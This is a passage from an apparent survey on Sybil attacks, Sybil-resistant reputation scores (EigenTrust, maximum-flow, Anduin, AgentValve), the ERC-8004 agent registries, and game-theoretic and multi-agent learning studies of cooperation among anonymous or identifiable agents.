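A test has to demand something that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. But it must also be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 50 times as much computing power can pass as 50 participants. All the names also have to be tested at the same moment, because otherwise a single computer can pass the test for one name after another, without limit. Tests of storage space avoid this problem, because the tester can keep checking that the data for every name is still stored, but they use up most of an honest participant's storage.

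Vouching doesn't help much, because if five accepted names can vouch for a new one, an attacker that gets five names accepted can use them to bring in any number of others. Under the same rule, if 100 honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest computer can pass as 20 participants by showing a different name to each group of five.

Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, unless all participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests. He considered neither condition realistic in a large network. He also pointed out that some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, one storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them.

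### Why copying defeats a public score

A network that can't keep false names out could instead use scores that false names don't affect. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can do this. A score is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the agents leaves it unchanged. Such a score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who gave them.

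An attacker can exploit this by copying the pattern of ratings. In the earlier EigenTrust example, A scored 0.476, B 0.429 and C 0.095. Suppose C creates three new names and has them rate one another exactly as A, B and C do. The copy of A is in the same position as A, so a symmetric score must be the same for both. With EigenTrust's equal starting scores and no pre-trusted agents, each gets 0.238. C, which was in last place, now owns a name tied for first, and its four names hold 55% of the network's trust.

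Naming pre-trusted agents breaks the symmetry, because a copy of a pre-trusted agent isn't pre-trusted. But *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* still classifies EigenTrust as not Sybil-proof. False names can still keep trust circulating among themselves, as C and its accomplice D did.

Agents can break the symmetry more reliably if each measures trust from its own position. An attacker's copy of agent A can't replace A as the starting point, because A knows which agent it is. Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which such scores, based on paths or flows through the network, are Sybil-proof.

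### A maximum-flow score

Suppose A trusts B up to 5 and C up to 3. B trusts D up to 4 and M up to 2, while C trusts D up to 3 and M up to 1. D's maximum-flow score is the most that could flow from A to D at once if these links were pipes with those capacities. The route through B carries 4 and the route through C carries 3, so D scores 7. M scores 2 + 1 = 3.

M then creates 1,000 false names, and each declares that it trusts M up to 10:

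| How A might score them | D | M before | M with 1,000 false names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents that trust it | 2 | 2 | 1,002 |
| Total trust it receives | 7 | 3 | 10,003 |
| Maximum flow from A | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Every route from A to M, or to any of M's false names, uses the link from B to M or the link from C to M. Together these links carry at most 3, and only B and C can increase them. M can add any number of names and links on its own side without changing that limit. M can still gain by persuading an honest agent to trust it more, either by behaving well or by deception.

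Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this stops any false name from scoring higher than the attacker could, but does not limit how many names reach that score. If M passes its trust on to all 1,000 names, each of them also scores 3. An agent that does a favour worth 3 for anyone with that score could then do 1,001 favours for M.

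The remedy is to make the names share the capacity. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that does this for votes on online content. SumUp sends votes through the trust network together, so the number of bogus votes can't exceed the number of links that honest users have given to attackers.

### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a real-world test of what happens when anyone can register names and rate them. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. The standard defines three registries on each chain. The identity registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry records ratings, and the validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work.

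*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of the system across several blockchains. The researchers collected every registration and rating up to May 13, 2026, but left out the validation registry because they found no working version of it on these chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
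| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents are little more than reserved names, and their reputations rest on little evidence. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but only from accounts it has on record. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain have no proof of payment and no link to a task, so nobody can check that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Reviewers also use different scales, sometimes under the same label, and the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Xiong and colleagues calculated that a single rating, costing between a quarter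 of a cent and six cents in fees, could usually move an agent's average past 90 out of 100.

ERC-8004 deliberately leaves scoring and protection against false names to other services, and its specification warns against averaging everybody's ratings. According to Xiong and colleagues, the services meant to judge the reviewers don't exist yet.

### How certain is the flagging?

A new account on these blockchains normally needs money from another account before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back to its origin and grouped reviewers whose funding had the same origin, including across chains. They ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain.

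A common source of money is weaker evidence of coordination than a common owner, because thousands of unrelated people can get their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange. Leaving out smart contracts doesn't solve this, because exchanges also pay customers from ordinary accounts. A platform that sets up accounts for its users could create the same pattern. Some flagged reviewers may therefore be independent. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates, although their abstract presents the percentages as coordinated Sybil behaviour.

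Coordination is much more likely in the largest groups, given how they behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote about three-quarters of all ratings. They gave 312 agents 21,863 ratings, 73% of which were scores of 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, which each gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the accounts was ever active again. The operator funded them through a smart contract, so the main method, which can also wrongly link independent accounts, would probably have missed them.

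Coordinated ratings can raise or lower an agent's score. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Some groups may be automated services that rate every agent they can find. Even if such a service is honest, its 20 accounts should count as one opinion.

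The percentages are best read as the share of reviewers that can't be assumed to be independent. Even without these percentages, the ratings would be a poor basis for trust, because almost none of them comes with evidence of a real transaction.

### What Xiong and colleagues recommend

They propose six changes to the standard:

1. Define a single test of whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it.
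2. Fix a unit and a range for each type of rating, and average only ratings of the same type.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or something similar, and limit each reviewer's influence. (On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.)
4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least show which ratings do.
5. Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it, for example by taking a deposit that dishonest reviewers lose.
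6. Limit influence per owner or funder instead of per account, and stop owners from rating their agents through accounts they have funded.

Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested these changes. The second and third are easy to justify, because they make scores more meaningful even when all reviewers are honest. The sixth would treat an exchange's customers as a single reviewer unless the registry made an exception for exchanges. The fourth has a gap too, because an actor with two accounts can make a real payment to itself that anyone can verify, and still keep the money.

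### Ratings based on payments

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this gap with flow-based scores in *Anduin*. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital currency used for most of the payments they studied. Circle therefore has a commercial interest in showing that payment records can make such markets safe.

The data come from x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services automatically. They cover 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, recorded on 16 blockchains between March 23 and August 26, 2026. The payments involved 162,882 buyers and 50,390 providers, and the median payment was one cent.

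To rate a new provider for a buyer, Anduin starts from the providers the buyer has already paid. It finds other customers of those providers and looks at what they have paid the new one. Suppose a buyer has paid its usual provider $4. Two other customers have paid that provider $8 and $1, and have paid the new one the same amounts. Ramji and colleagues compare three scores:

- Plain maximum flow gives 4, because everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 link.
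- Working out the flow through each customer separately and adding the results gives 4 + 1 = 5.
- The amplified score multiplies the buyer's link by the number of such customers, here two, and lets them share the $8. The result is 8.

An attacker can create false customers that pay its own provider, at the cost of only the fees. But these customers count only if they have also paid a provider that the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends m dollars at such providers can raise any of the three scores to at most m, however many names it creates.

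They tested the scores on 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time, measuring how often the score had ranked that provider first among about 380 candidates on average. They also added a fake provider to the data and calculated the least an attacker with unlimited false names would have to spend to rank first with all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 between them.

| Score | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
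|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers the provider has | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of those who share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The amplified score predicts buyers' choices about as well as the second method, but manipulating it to reach first place costs 23 times as much. The headline claim that manipulation costs 20% of the buyers' total spending is based on this result. Plain maximum flow is also harder to manipulate than the second method, but it gave several candidates the same top score for 78% of buyers, so it's of little use for choosing between them.

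The 20% cost applies only to an attacker that wants to rank first with every buyer. A place in the top ten costs less than 3%. Ranking first with only the biggest buyer costs $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer spent, so an attacker that expects to take more than $291 from this buyer would profit. The true cost may be lower, because the attacker gets real services for its payments to honest providers and may be able to use or resell them.

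The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider. It therefore doesn't cover a provider that earns a genuine high score by serving customers well for a few months and then cheats them. The tests also measure whether a score predicts what buyers choose, not whether they get good service.

### Limiting what buyers can lose

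*AgentValve* drops the question of who deserves a high score and limits how much money can reach agents that nobody honest has vouched for. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, again give each trust link a capacity, but each payment uses some of it up:

1. A buyer can make a payment only if the links between it and the provider have enough free capacity to cover the amount.
2. The system transfers the money and reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it in the meantime.
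3. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes free again and the buyer gains a direct link to the provider, worth the amount paid. A neutral verdict, or none before the deadline, only frees the capacity.
4. If the buyer reports that it was cheated, the reserved capacity disappears for good.

This deals with Stannat and colleagues' objection. In the example with A, B, C and M, M and its 1,000 names together can have at most 3 at risk at any time, instead of 3 each. Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 false names. Under two ordinary scoring rules, the amount buyers could lose grew in proportion to the number of names, but under AgentValve it stayed the same.

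The limit applies at any one moment and doesn't cap losses over time. If buyers don't notice they were cheated until after the deadline, the capacity is freed and the attacker can use it for the next fraud. An attacker can also behave well for a while to gain more links.

Buyers can also abuse the system by making false complaints that destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the number of links in a route. With a cap of six links, a dishonest buyer can destroy at most five units of honest agents' capacity for every unit it has paid them.

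For small purchases, the cost is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a common payment on Ethereum would cost 4 to 21 cents. The median payment in the data from Ramji and colleagues was one cent.

### The price for honest newcomers

An honest newcomer that nobody has vouched for has a maximum-flow score of zero, just like a false name with no links to honest agents. More computation can't tell them apart, because the network contains no information about either.

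Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and it can't rate a provider until a customer connected to the buyer has paid it. Even with 90 days of payments to work from, about 9% of the 813 buyers chose a provider that Anduin couldn't score for them. With 15 days of payments, about 30% did. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. Of 100 sampled payments, 44 were too large for the links between buyer and provider, whatever route they took.

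Sparse links also lower q, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. A score from one agent's standpoint is harder to fake than a public score, but it covers fewer partners, while a public score gives every agent some information about every other agent.

AgentValve lets a new provider buy its first link with a nonrefundable fee. An agent that the system trusts from the start extends the provider the same amount of trust. A cheat that pays $10 can therefore take only $10 at first, so creating names in bulk isn't profitable by itself. Honest newcomers also pay the fee, much as they pay dues where names are free to change. For new buyers, Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a list of approved providers.

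Both solutions bring back the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary, since someone has to choose the trusted agents or approve the list. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes an inherent trade-off between a reputation system's being widely applicable, working without trusted parties and resisting Sybil attacks.

Buyers can also take a chance on strangers if they set a single budget for all of them. A buyer that risks $5 on each stranger could lose $5,000 to one actor with 1,000 names. A total budget of $5 a day for strangers limits the loss to that amount, but the false names still crowd out honest newcomers. If 10 honest newcomers are mixed in with the 1,000 false names, a buyer that picks at random would choose an honest one about 1% of the time.

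## Strangers who meet once: where reputation stops working

Anonymous agents have nothing to link one encounter to the next, not even a false name that they keep using. If A cheats B, B can't recognise A later or warn others about A, and A's next partner has no record to check. Under random matching in a large population, nearly every meeting is in effect a one-off, where defecting earns c more than cooperating. Economists have found a way for cooperation to survive even here, but it requires conditions that large populations rarely meet.

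### Contagious punishment

Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that anonymous players who meet at random can sustain cooperation through contagion strategies, as Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) call them in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. Each player cooperates until it sees someone defect, and then defects against everyone. If A defects against B, B can't find A again, so it defects against its next partner instead. That partner does the same to the one after, and defection spreads until A has nobody left to exploit.

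Suppose four agents play the donation game in two random pairs each round, with b = 5 and c = 1, and A defects against B. A gets 5 instead of 4, and both of them defect from then on. In each later round there is a one-in-three chance that they meet each other and get nothing, while C and D carry on cooperating. Otherwise they meet C and D, A collects another 5, and after that all four defect for good. A therefore gets 5 twice and then nothing, while an agent in a cooperating population gets 4 every round. With a discount factor γ, honesty is at least as good if

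4/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + 10γ/(3 − γ),

which requires γ to be at least 0.38. If the same two agents always met, 0.2 would be enough.

Larger populations need more patience, but not as much more as one might expect, because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round:

| Agents | Rounds until over half defect | Lowest γ at which the first defection doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 or 3 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.76 |
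| 1,000 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.88 |

The threat also has to be credible. After A cheats B, B may prefer to keep cooperating, because cheating other partners helps destroy the cooperation B still benefits from. In the four-agent example, B would rather wait a round before cheating if γ is above 0.9. Very patient agents would therefore not carry out the punishment, so the threat would deter A less.

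Ellison's solution was an occasional, random public signal after which all agents forgive and start again. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the signal comes in 10% of rounds. Agents then weigh the punishment as if γ were 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. This is high enough to deter A and low enough for B to carry out the threat.

Camera and Casari found in a laboratory experiment that people could sustain cooperation even when anonymous, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing one another raised it significantly. However, most participants used strategies that punish selectively, rather than punishing everyone as contagion does.

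### Errors in a large population

Under contagion, an accidental defection spreads exactly like a deliberate one. In a population of 10,000 where agents make one error per 1,000 actions, about ten agents defect by mistake in the first round. Their partners start defecting too, and agents make about ten more mistakes in the next round. Over half the population is defecting after about nine rounds.

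Forgiveness doesn't solve this, because after the signal for everyone to start again, the next round brings another ten errors on average. Only about one round in 22,000 has none. An agent has little to lose by cheating, since punishment is coming anyway.

Ellison nevertheless showed that his arrangement tolerates a small amount of noise and stays nearly efficient, while Friedman proved in 1999 that the value of the same game is zero. Friedman and Resnick explain that the two results take limits in a different order. Let M be the number of agents, ε the error rate, and V the best average payoff, where 1 is full cooperation and 0 is full defection:

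- Ellison: first ε → 0, then M → ∞. V approaches 1.
- Friedman: first M → ∞, then ε → 0. V approaches 0.

The result depends on Mε, the average number of errors per round. Ellison's order of limits makes errors so rare that even the whole population hardly ever produces one. With 10,000 agents, an error rate of one in a billion means one error every 100,000 rounds, which leaves plenty of time to recover. Friedman's order keeps the error rate fixed while the population grows, so the number of errors per round grows without limit. Lowering the error rate afterwards doesn't help, because the population is already large enough to produce many errors at any rate above zero.

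The function 1/(1 + Mε) behaves the same way. Its limit is 1 if ε goes to zero first and 0 if M goes to infinity first.

Both theorems are correct, but Friedman's order fits large online populations better. Friedman and Resnick choose it because they expect at least one error per period. It also fits learning agents, which can defect by accident when they explore. Anastassacos and colleagues placed Q-learners under stern judging and had them pick a random action 10% of the time, so even a committed cooperator would defect in 5% of its encounters. With 200 two-agent encounters per episode, a population of ten such cooperators would average 20 accidental defections.

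### A few permanent defectors

Ellison himself warned that contagion would fail if a single "crazy" player always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved something much stronger. If a large anonymous population probably contains some permanent defectors, and nobody knows exactly how many, no strategy can sustain cooperation, however patient the other agents are. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Nobody can tell which kind of partner it is facing, so permanent defectors receive as much help as anyone else. They earn at least c more than a cooperator in every round.
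2. Any other agent could imitate them. The population would then behave exactly as if it contained one more permanent defector.
3. If 101 permanent defectors are about as likely as 100, the others can hardly respond to the difference. The imitator therefore earns about as much as a permanent defector does already.
4. If agents cooperated more than rarely, each of them would gain by imitating the defectors. In equilibrium, they therefore hardly cooperate at all.

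Their bound limits a population of 10,000 agents to about 28% of the possible gains from cooperation if each agent has a 1% chance of being a permanent defector, with b = 5 and c = 1. With a million agents, the limit is about 3%.

The third step depends on uncertainty about the number of defectors. If everyone knew that the number was always even, for instance, a single imitator would make it odd and reveal its presence. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this case rather artificial. Their assumption is much closer to an open network whose operator doesn't know how many faulty or hostile programs are connected to it.

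### How small a record is enough

Cooperation can recover with very little information if each record stays attached to the right agent. When names are fixed in Friedman and Resnick's model, agents need to know only whether their partner followed the rule in the previous period, which takes one bit per agent. As errors become rare, the average payoff approaches 1, even in a very large population.

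Whoever updates the bit still needs to know about the partner as well as the action, because an agent that refuses to help an offender has followed the rule. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) models large populations with random matching, in which agents come and go and their records hold limited information. If updates can depend on what both partners did, an equilibrium can support any action that leaves agents strictly better off than the worst the others could force on them, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If updates can depend only on the agent's own action, equilibria can support fewer actions.

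A simple count of an agent's past defections records only that agent's actions. Agents could cooperate with partners whose count is below some limit and defect against the rest. The limit leaves room for accidents. An agent that defects by mistake once per 1,000 actions and stays for 1,000 rounds has only about a 1 in 270 chance of making at least five mistakes.

The count has the same weakness as image scoring, because refusing to help a defector adds to the agent's own count. Whether the count still works depends on the payoffs. Suppose that one more defection on its record lowers an agent's future payoffs by 2. The agent will cooperate with a good partner if exploiting that partner would gain it only 1. It will still defect against a bad partner if cooperating would lower its payoff by 3. In the donation game both amounts are c, so no penalty can make an agent strictly prefer to treat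 the two partners differently. Own-action records therefore work best in games where an agent loses more by being exploited than it gains by exploiting someone.

### People and learning agents in Clean Up

The theory predicts a sharp difference between agents with records and agents without. McKee, Hughes and colleagues looked for this difference in both people and learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021). They used a game called Clean Up, in which five players share a small grid with an orchard and a river. Players earn a point for each apple they pick, but pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of new apples. Anyone can clean the river, which benefits all five, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. Players can also pay to fine one another.

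The researchers recruited 120 people and put them in 24 groups. Each group played seven two-minute rounds in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one, and half the groups played the anonymous rounds first. In the identifiable condition, every player had their own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked the same, and players could see only their own bar. The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five.

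| Average per group and round | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Identifiable people earned 25% more points and cleaned 18% more than anonymous ones. Identifiable agents earned 78% more points and cleaned 41% more. All these differences were far larger than chance would explain. People's points can't be compared with agents' points, because apples grew at different rates and the rounds had different lengths. Identifiable groups also shared the cleaning more evenly over time. In the researchers' analysis, better turn-taking accounted for nearly half of the agents' extra points and 29% of the people's.

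The human results are good evidence that visibility matters. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. But the experiment added names and records together, so it can't separate their effects. It also didn't test one-off encounters. The same five people stayed together throughout, which may be why anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones.

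The agents' results are weaker evidence, because the designers built concern for reputation into the reward. At each step, an agent loses about 2.7 points for every unit its recent cleaning is below the group's average, and about 0.18 for every unit above it. At the cleaning rates in the identifiable condition, an agent that never cleaned would lose at least 6 points per step. A typical agent picked one apple every eight steps. Cleaning was therefore worthwhile even if no other agent responded to it.

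The anonymous condition was also different for the agents, who could still see how much others cleaned, but only within nine squares. Cleaning beyond that range wasn't counted in the comparison, which weakened the penalty for doing less than others. The experiment shows how agents with this reward behave when they see less of one another, but not whether purely self-interested agents can learn to cooperate for the sake of their reputation.

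### Learners that can or can't recognise opponents

Recognising an opponent doesn't necessarily increase cooperation. In the 2026 experiment by Son and colleagues, mutual cooperation was lowest when learners saw an opponent's identity but only its last action. It peaked early at about 40%, then fell to about 20% and kept declining. The researchers attribute this to an unequal burden of learning. A defector that few others choose only has to learn to exploit the partner it picks, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against several exploiters separately.

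In a separate test without identities or choice of partner, the same learners did worse when they had many neighbours. Son and colleagues explain this by considering an agent that faces tit-for-tat players. With their payoffs, the agent's best response is steady cooperation when γ is above 0.2, but only if it keeps meeting opponents of that kind. An agent with many neighbours keeps meeting different kinds, which has much the same effect as lowering γ.

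The average distance between agents also affected how often they defected. In one type of network, the researchers kept the number of links constant and rewired some of them as shortcuts. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when agents were more than 3.5 links apart on average, but rose above 90% in some runs when they were less than three links apart. Defection spread much as it does in Kandori and Ellison's models, except that these agents defected out of learned habit rather than to carry out an organised threat.

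None of these learners met complete strangers. Even without identities, they saw the opponent's last action, and that is already a small record.

### What the learning experiments assume about identity

The experiments in earlier sections also relied on lasting names, though the papers often don't emphasize this. The table compares six set-ups, including COOPER, which learns its own rule for judging others, and ALIGN, whose language models write public gossip.

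| Experiment | Agents | Expected meetings per pair | Who keeps the record | Can names change? | Are reports truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging, Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) | 10 | 4.4 per episode | A central authority | No | Yes, with 1 error in 1,000 |
| COOPER, Song and colleagues | 10 | 5.6 per episode | Each agent, which shares scores with neighbours | No | Assumed, except in one test |
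| Gossip Agents' Prisoner's Dilemma, Wu and Silva | 15 | 286 per episode | Each agent, plus an average over the population | No | Assumed |
| Partner selection, Son and colleagues | 32 | About 12,900 per run, if choices were random | The simulation | No | Yes |
| Clean Up, McKee and colleagues | 5 per group | Together throughout | The simulation | No | Yes |
| ALIGN | 9 | 1 | A public log that recipients write | No | Up to the recipient |

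The figure of 4.4 is the average number of meetings per pair, from 200 random encounters divided among 45 possible pairs. In Gossip Agents, each agent sits with 4 of the 14 others in each of 1,000 rounds, so each pair sits together about 286 times on average (1,000 × 4/14).

COOPER is ambiguous about how often the same two agents meet. In the main text, two of the ten agents meet at each of 50 steps, so each of the 45 possible pairs would meet 1.1 times on average. In the appendix, all ten agents pair up at every step, so each agent plays 50 games against nine possible partners, or about 5.6 with each. Song and colleagues mention about five encounters per pair elsewhere, which fits only the appendix.

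Repeated meetings allow direct reciprocity only if an agent can recognise its partner. The Q-learners under stern judging saw only labels of good or bad, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular agent. COOPER can, because it adjusts a partner's score using the pair's last two encounters, so its cooperation may owe as much to direct reciprocity as to reputation. A Gossip Agent sees its opinions of its four tablemates sorted from lowest to highest, without names. It can decide without recognising anyone, but the system that forms and averages those opinions has to recognise each agent.

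ALIGN comes closest to a world of strangers because no two agents meet twice, but most of its models cooperated only when every agent appeared in a public log under a fixed name.

The results are also limited evidence about a decentralised network. The table's middle columns show that in three of the six rows, a central authority or the simulation itself supplies an accurate record. Song and colleagues did test dishonest gossip, which reduced COOPER's cooperation by more than a third.

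### Tests for dependence on identity

Three changes to an experiment would show how much its cooperation depends on identity. Each change needs to be tested both with and without further learning. Testing the trained agents without further learning shows whether they use identity information. Letting them keep learning shows whether they still have an incentive to cooperate, since they may continue cooperating for a while after the incentive is gone.

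**Shuffle the names.** Before each meeting, the simulation gives an agent someone else's record with probability s. If it was worth cooperating when γq > c/b, the condition becomes

γq(1 − s) > c/b.

With c/b = 0.2, γ = 0.99 and every record visible, cooperation should remain worthwhile until s reaches about 80%. For the payoffs in most of COOPER's tests, where c/b is 0.6, the limit is about 39%. If agents that continue to learn still cooperate when s is well above the limit for their payoffs, something other than reputation is probably sustaining their cooperation.

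In Gossip Agents, the reward for a good reputation could explain why cooperation is near 95%. A designer can check by shuffling the records other agents see while still rewarding each agent for its true reputation. If cooperation stays near 95%, the reward alone explains it.

Shuffling must also remove hidden clues to agents' identities. Son and colleagues point out that an earlier partner-selection experiment implicitly revealed candidates' identities to the network that chose partners. This can happen when each candidate always occupies the same place in the network's input. An agent's colour or fixed position on a grid can also reveal its identity.

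One way to test reputation among strangers is to enlarge the population while keeping the number of encounters per agent the same, so that each pair meets less often. Song and colleagues tested COOPER with 30 and 60 agents, but they lengthened the episodes to keep the number of meetings per pair at about five. Cooperation still fell, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents rarely met again. With 60 agents and the original 50 steps, each pair would meet 0.85 times on average.

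The stern-judging experiment would need 41 agents and 820 encounters per episode to reduce the average to one meeting per pair without changing the number of encounters per agent. Gossip Agents would need about 4,000 agents to do the same. Cooperation should survive this change if it depends on public records and those records still reach new partners, but it should fall if it depends on pairs meeting again.

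Deleting public records and private memories separately, before deleting both, helps show which of them cooperation depends on. If cooperation falls only when agents lose their private memories, they were relying on direct reciprocity. Some agents, including McKee and colleagues', have neural networks that carry information from one step to the next, so the designer has to clear that memory as well.

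If agents trust partners who have no record, deleting the records makes every defector look like an honest newcomer, and cooperation may hardly change at first. It falls only once agents learn that cheating no longer has consequences. If cooperation survives long retraining without records or memories, something else must be sustaining it, perhaps the rewards or the small number of partners.

### Platforms that keep names stable

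Many real agents don't meet as anonymous strangers. A marketplace can require accounts, record each account's history and show it to every potential partner. If agents deal with each other only in that marketplace, it is reasonable to assume fixed names, as these experiments do, and contagious punishment is unnecessary.

Friedman and Resnick report that eBay users can change their names, but their feedback moves with them. Feedback also affects what people do. After a mix-up, one buyer received a check for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment. Two studies they cite suggest that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for at least some products, but neither found a clear effect from positive comments.

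The protection depends on the registration process, because a seller with a new email address can open a new account. It also doesn't extend beyond the platform's own records. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented illnesses to gain sympathy in online support groups. When one group found her out and banned her, she moved to another that knew nothing about her. An agent that works across several marketplaces could do the same unless those marketplaces share records.

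Stable names may not be enough in a very large population. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, an earlier version of Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), reports that making identities visible didn't help much when some players never cooperated. Cooperation still failed once the group was large enough relative to the players' patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that communities can avoid this by splitting into smaller groups, though this means losing some profitable trades between groups. Publishing records is a less drastic option for a platform, since agents can then know how a partner behaves without having met it before.

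Records help less when agents can't withhold the benefits of cooperation from a defector. A seller can refuse to deal with a known cheat, but in the game Clean Up, a player that never cleans the river can still pick apples, even if everyone knows who it is. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023) that voluntary contributions to such shared goods fail in large populations when some players never contribute, even though players aren't anonymous.

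## Cooperation without a record of past conduct

Two agents that have no usable records of each other and will not meet again can still have reasons to cooperate. A third party can hold a deposit that an agent loses if it cheats, a designer can choose a task in which each agent benefits from helping others, or developers can train agents to give weight to one another's interests. Where none of these is practical, the agents need lasting identifiers so that others can track their conduct.

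### Deposits and escrow

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting earns an agent exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever its partner does. Suppose both agents first hand a deposit of 1.5 to an escrow service, a third party that holds money until a deal is over. The service returns the deposit to an agent that cooperates and keeps it if the agent defects. The agent's payoffs are then:

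| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Cooperating is now the best reply to either move, as it is with any deposit above 1. A cheat can come back under a new name, but it has already lost its deposit. Unlike an entry fee, the deposit is returned to an honest agent, though the agent can't use the money in the meantime.

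The service has to collect the deposit before the encounter. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that language-model agents typically exist for one task and then disappear, which leaves no agent to punish afterwards.

The service also has to find out what each agent did. Suppose it catches a defection with probability x and wrongly blames a cooperator with probability y. A deposit D then deters defection if

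(x − y)D > 1.

With x = 0.8 and y = 0.1, the deposit must be above 1.43, and honest agents lose at least 0.14 per encounter on average to the service's mistakes. If the service is only guessing, x equals y and no deposit is large enough. Escrow therefore works better for deals whose results are easy to check, such as whether a payment arrived, than for deals over the quality of advice. Somebody also has to watch the service, because it profits from false accusations if it keeps the forfeited deposits. If it passes them on to the victims instead, agents can profit by falsely accusing their partners.

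### Contracts between learning agents

Learning agents can also agree among themselves on the penalties. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. The contract takes effect only if all the others accept, and even then agents can choose any action.

One of their contracts makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5. Without the contract, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The contract changes these last two payoffs to 2.5 and 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still gets 1. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whether the other cooperates (3 against 2.5) or defects (1.5 against 1). Both should accept the contract, because each can expect 3 with it and 1 without it.

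Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if everyone can observe the game fully and the proposer has enough contracts to choose from, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. This guarantee is stronger than reputation's, under which permanent defection usually remains an equilibrium. But the proposer takes the whole gain. In the example, it could require the other agent to transfer almost 2 on signing, leaving that agent with barely more than 1 and the proposer with almost 5. A cap on transfers would be fairer but might rule out useful contracts. The guarantee also fails if several agents can make proposals.

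The experiments used groups of two, four and eight learners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts brought groups of every size to full cooperation, while agents that could only make voluntary gifts did much worse. In Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, a contract paid agents for each piece of waste they removed and charged the payment to the other agents.

Standard training did poorly in Clean Up with four or eight agents. Agents did better when they first practised under randomly chosen contracts and then learned which ones to propose and accept. In nearly every test of the more complex games, agents trained this way matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents.

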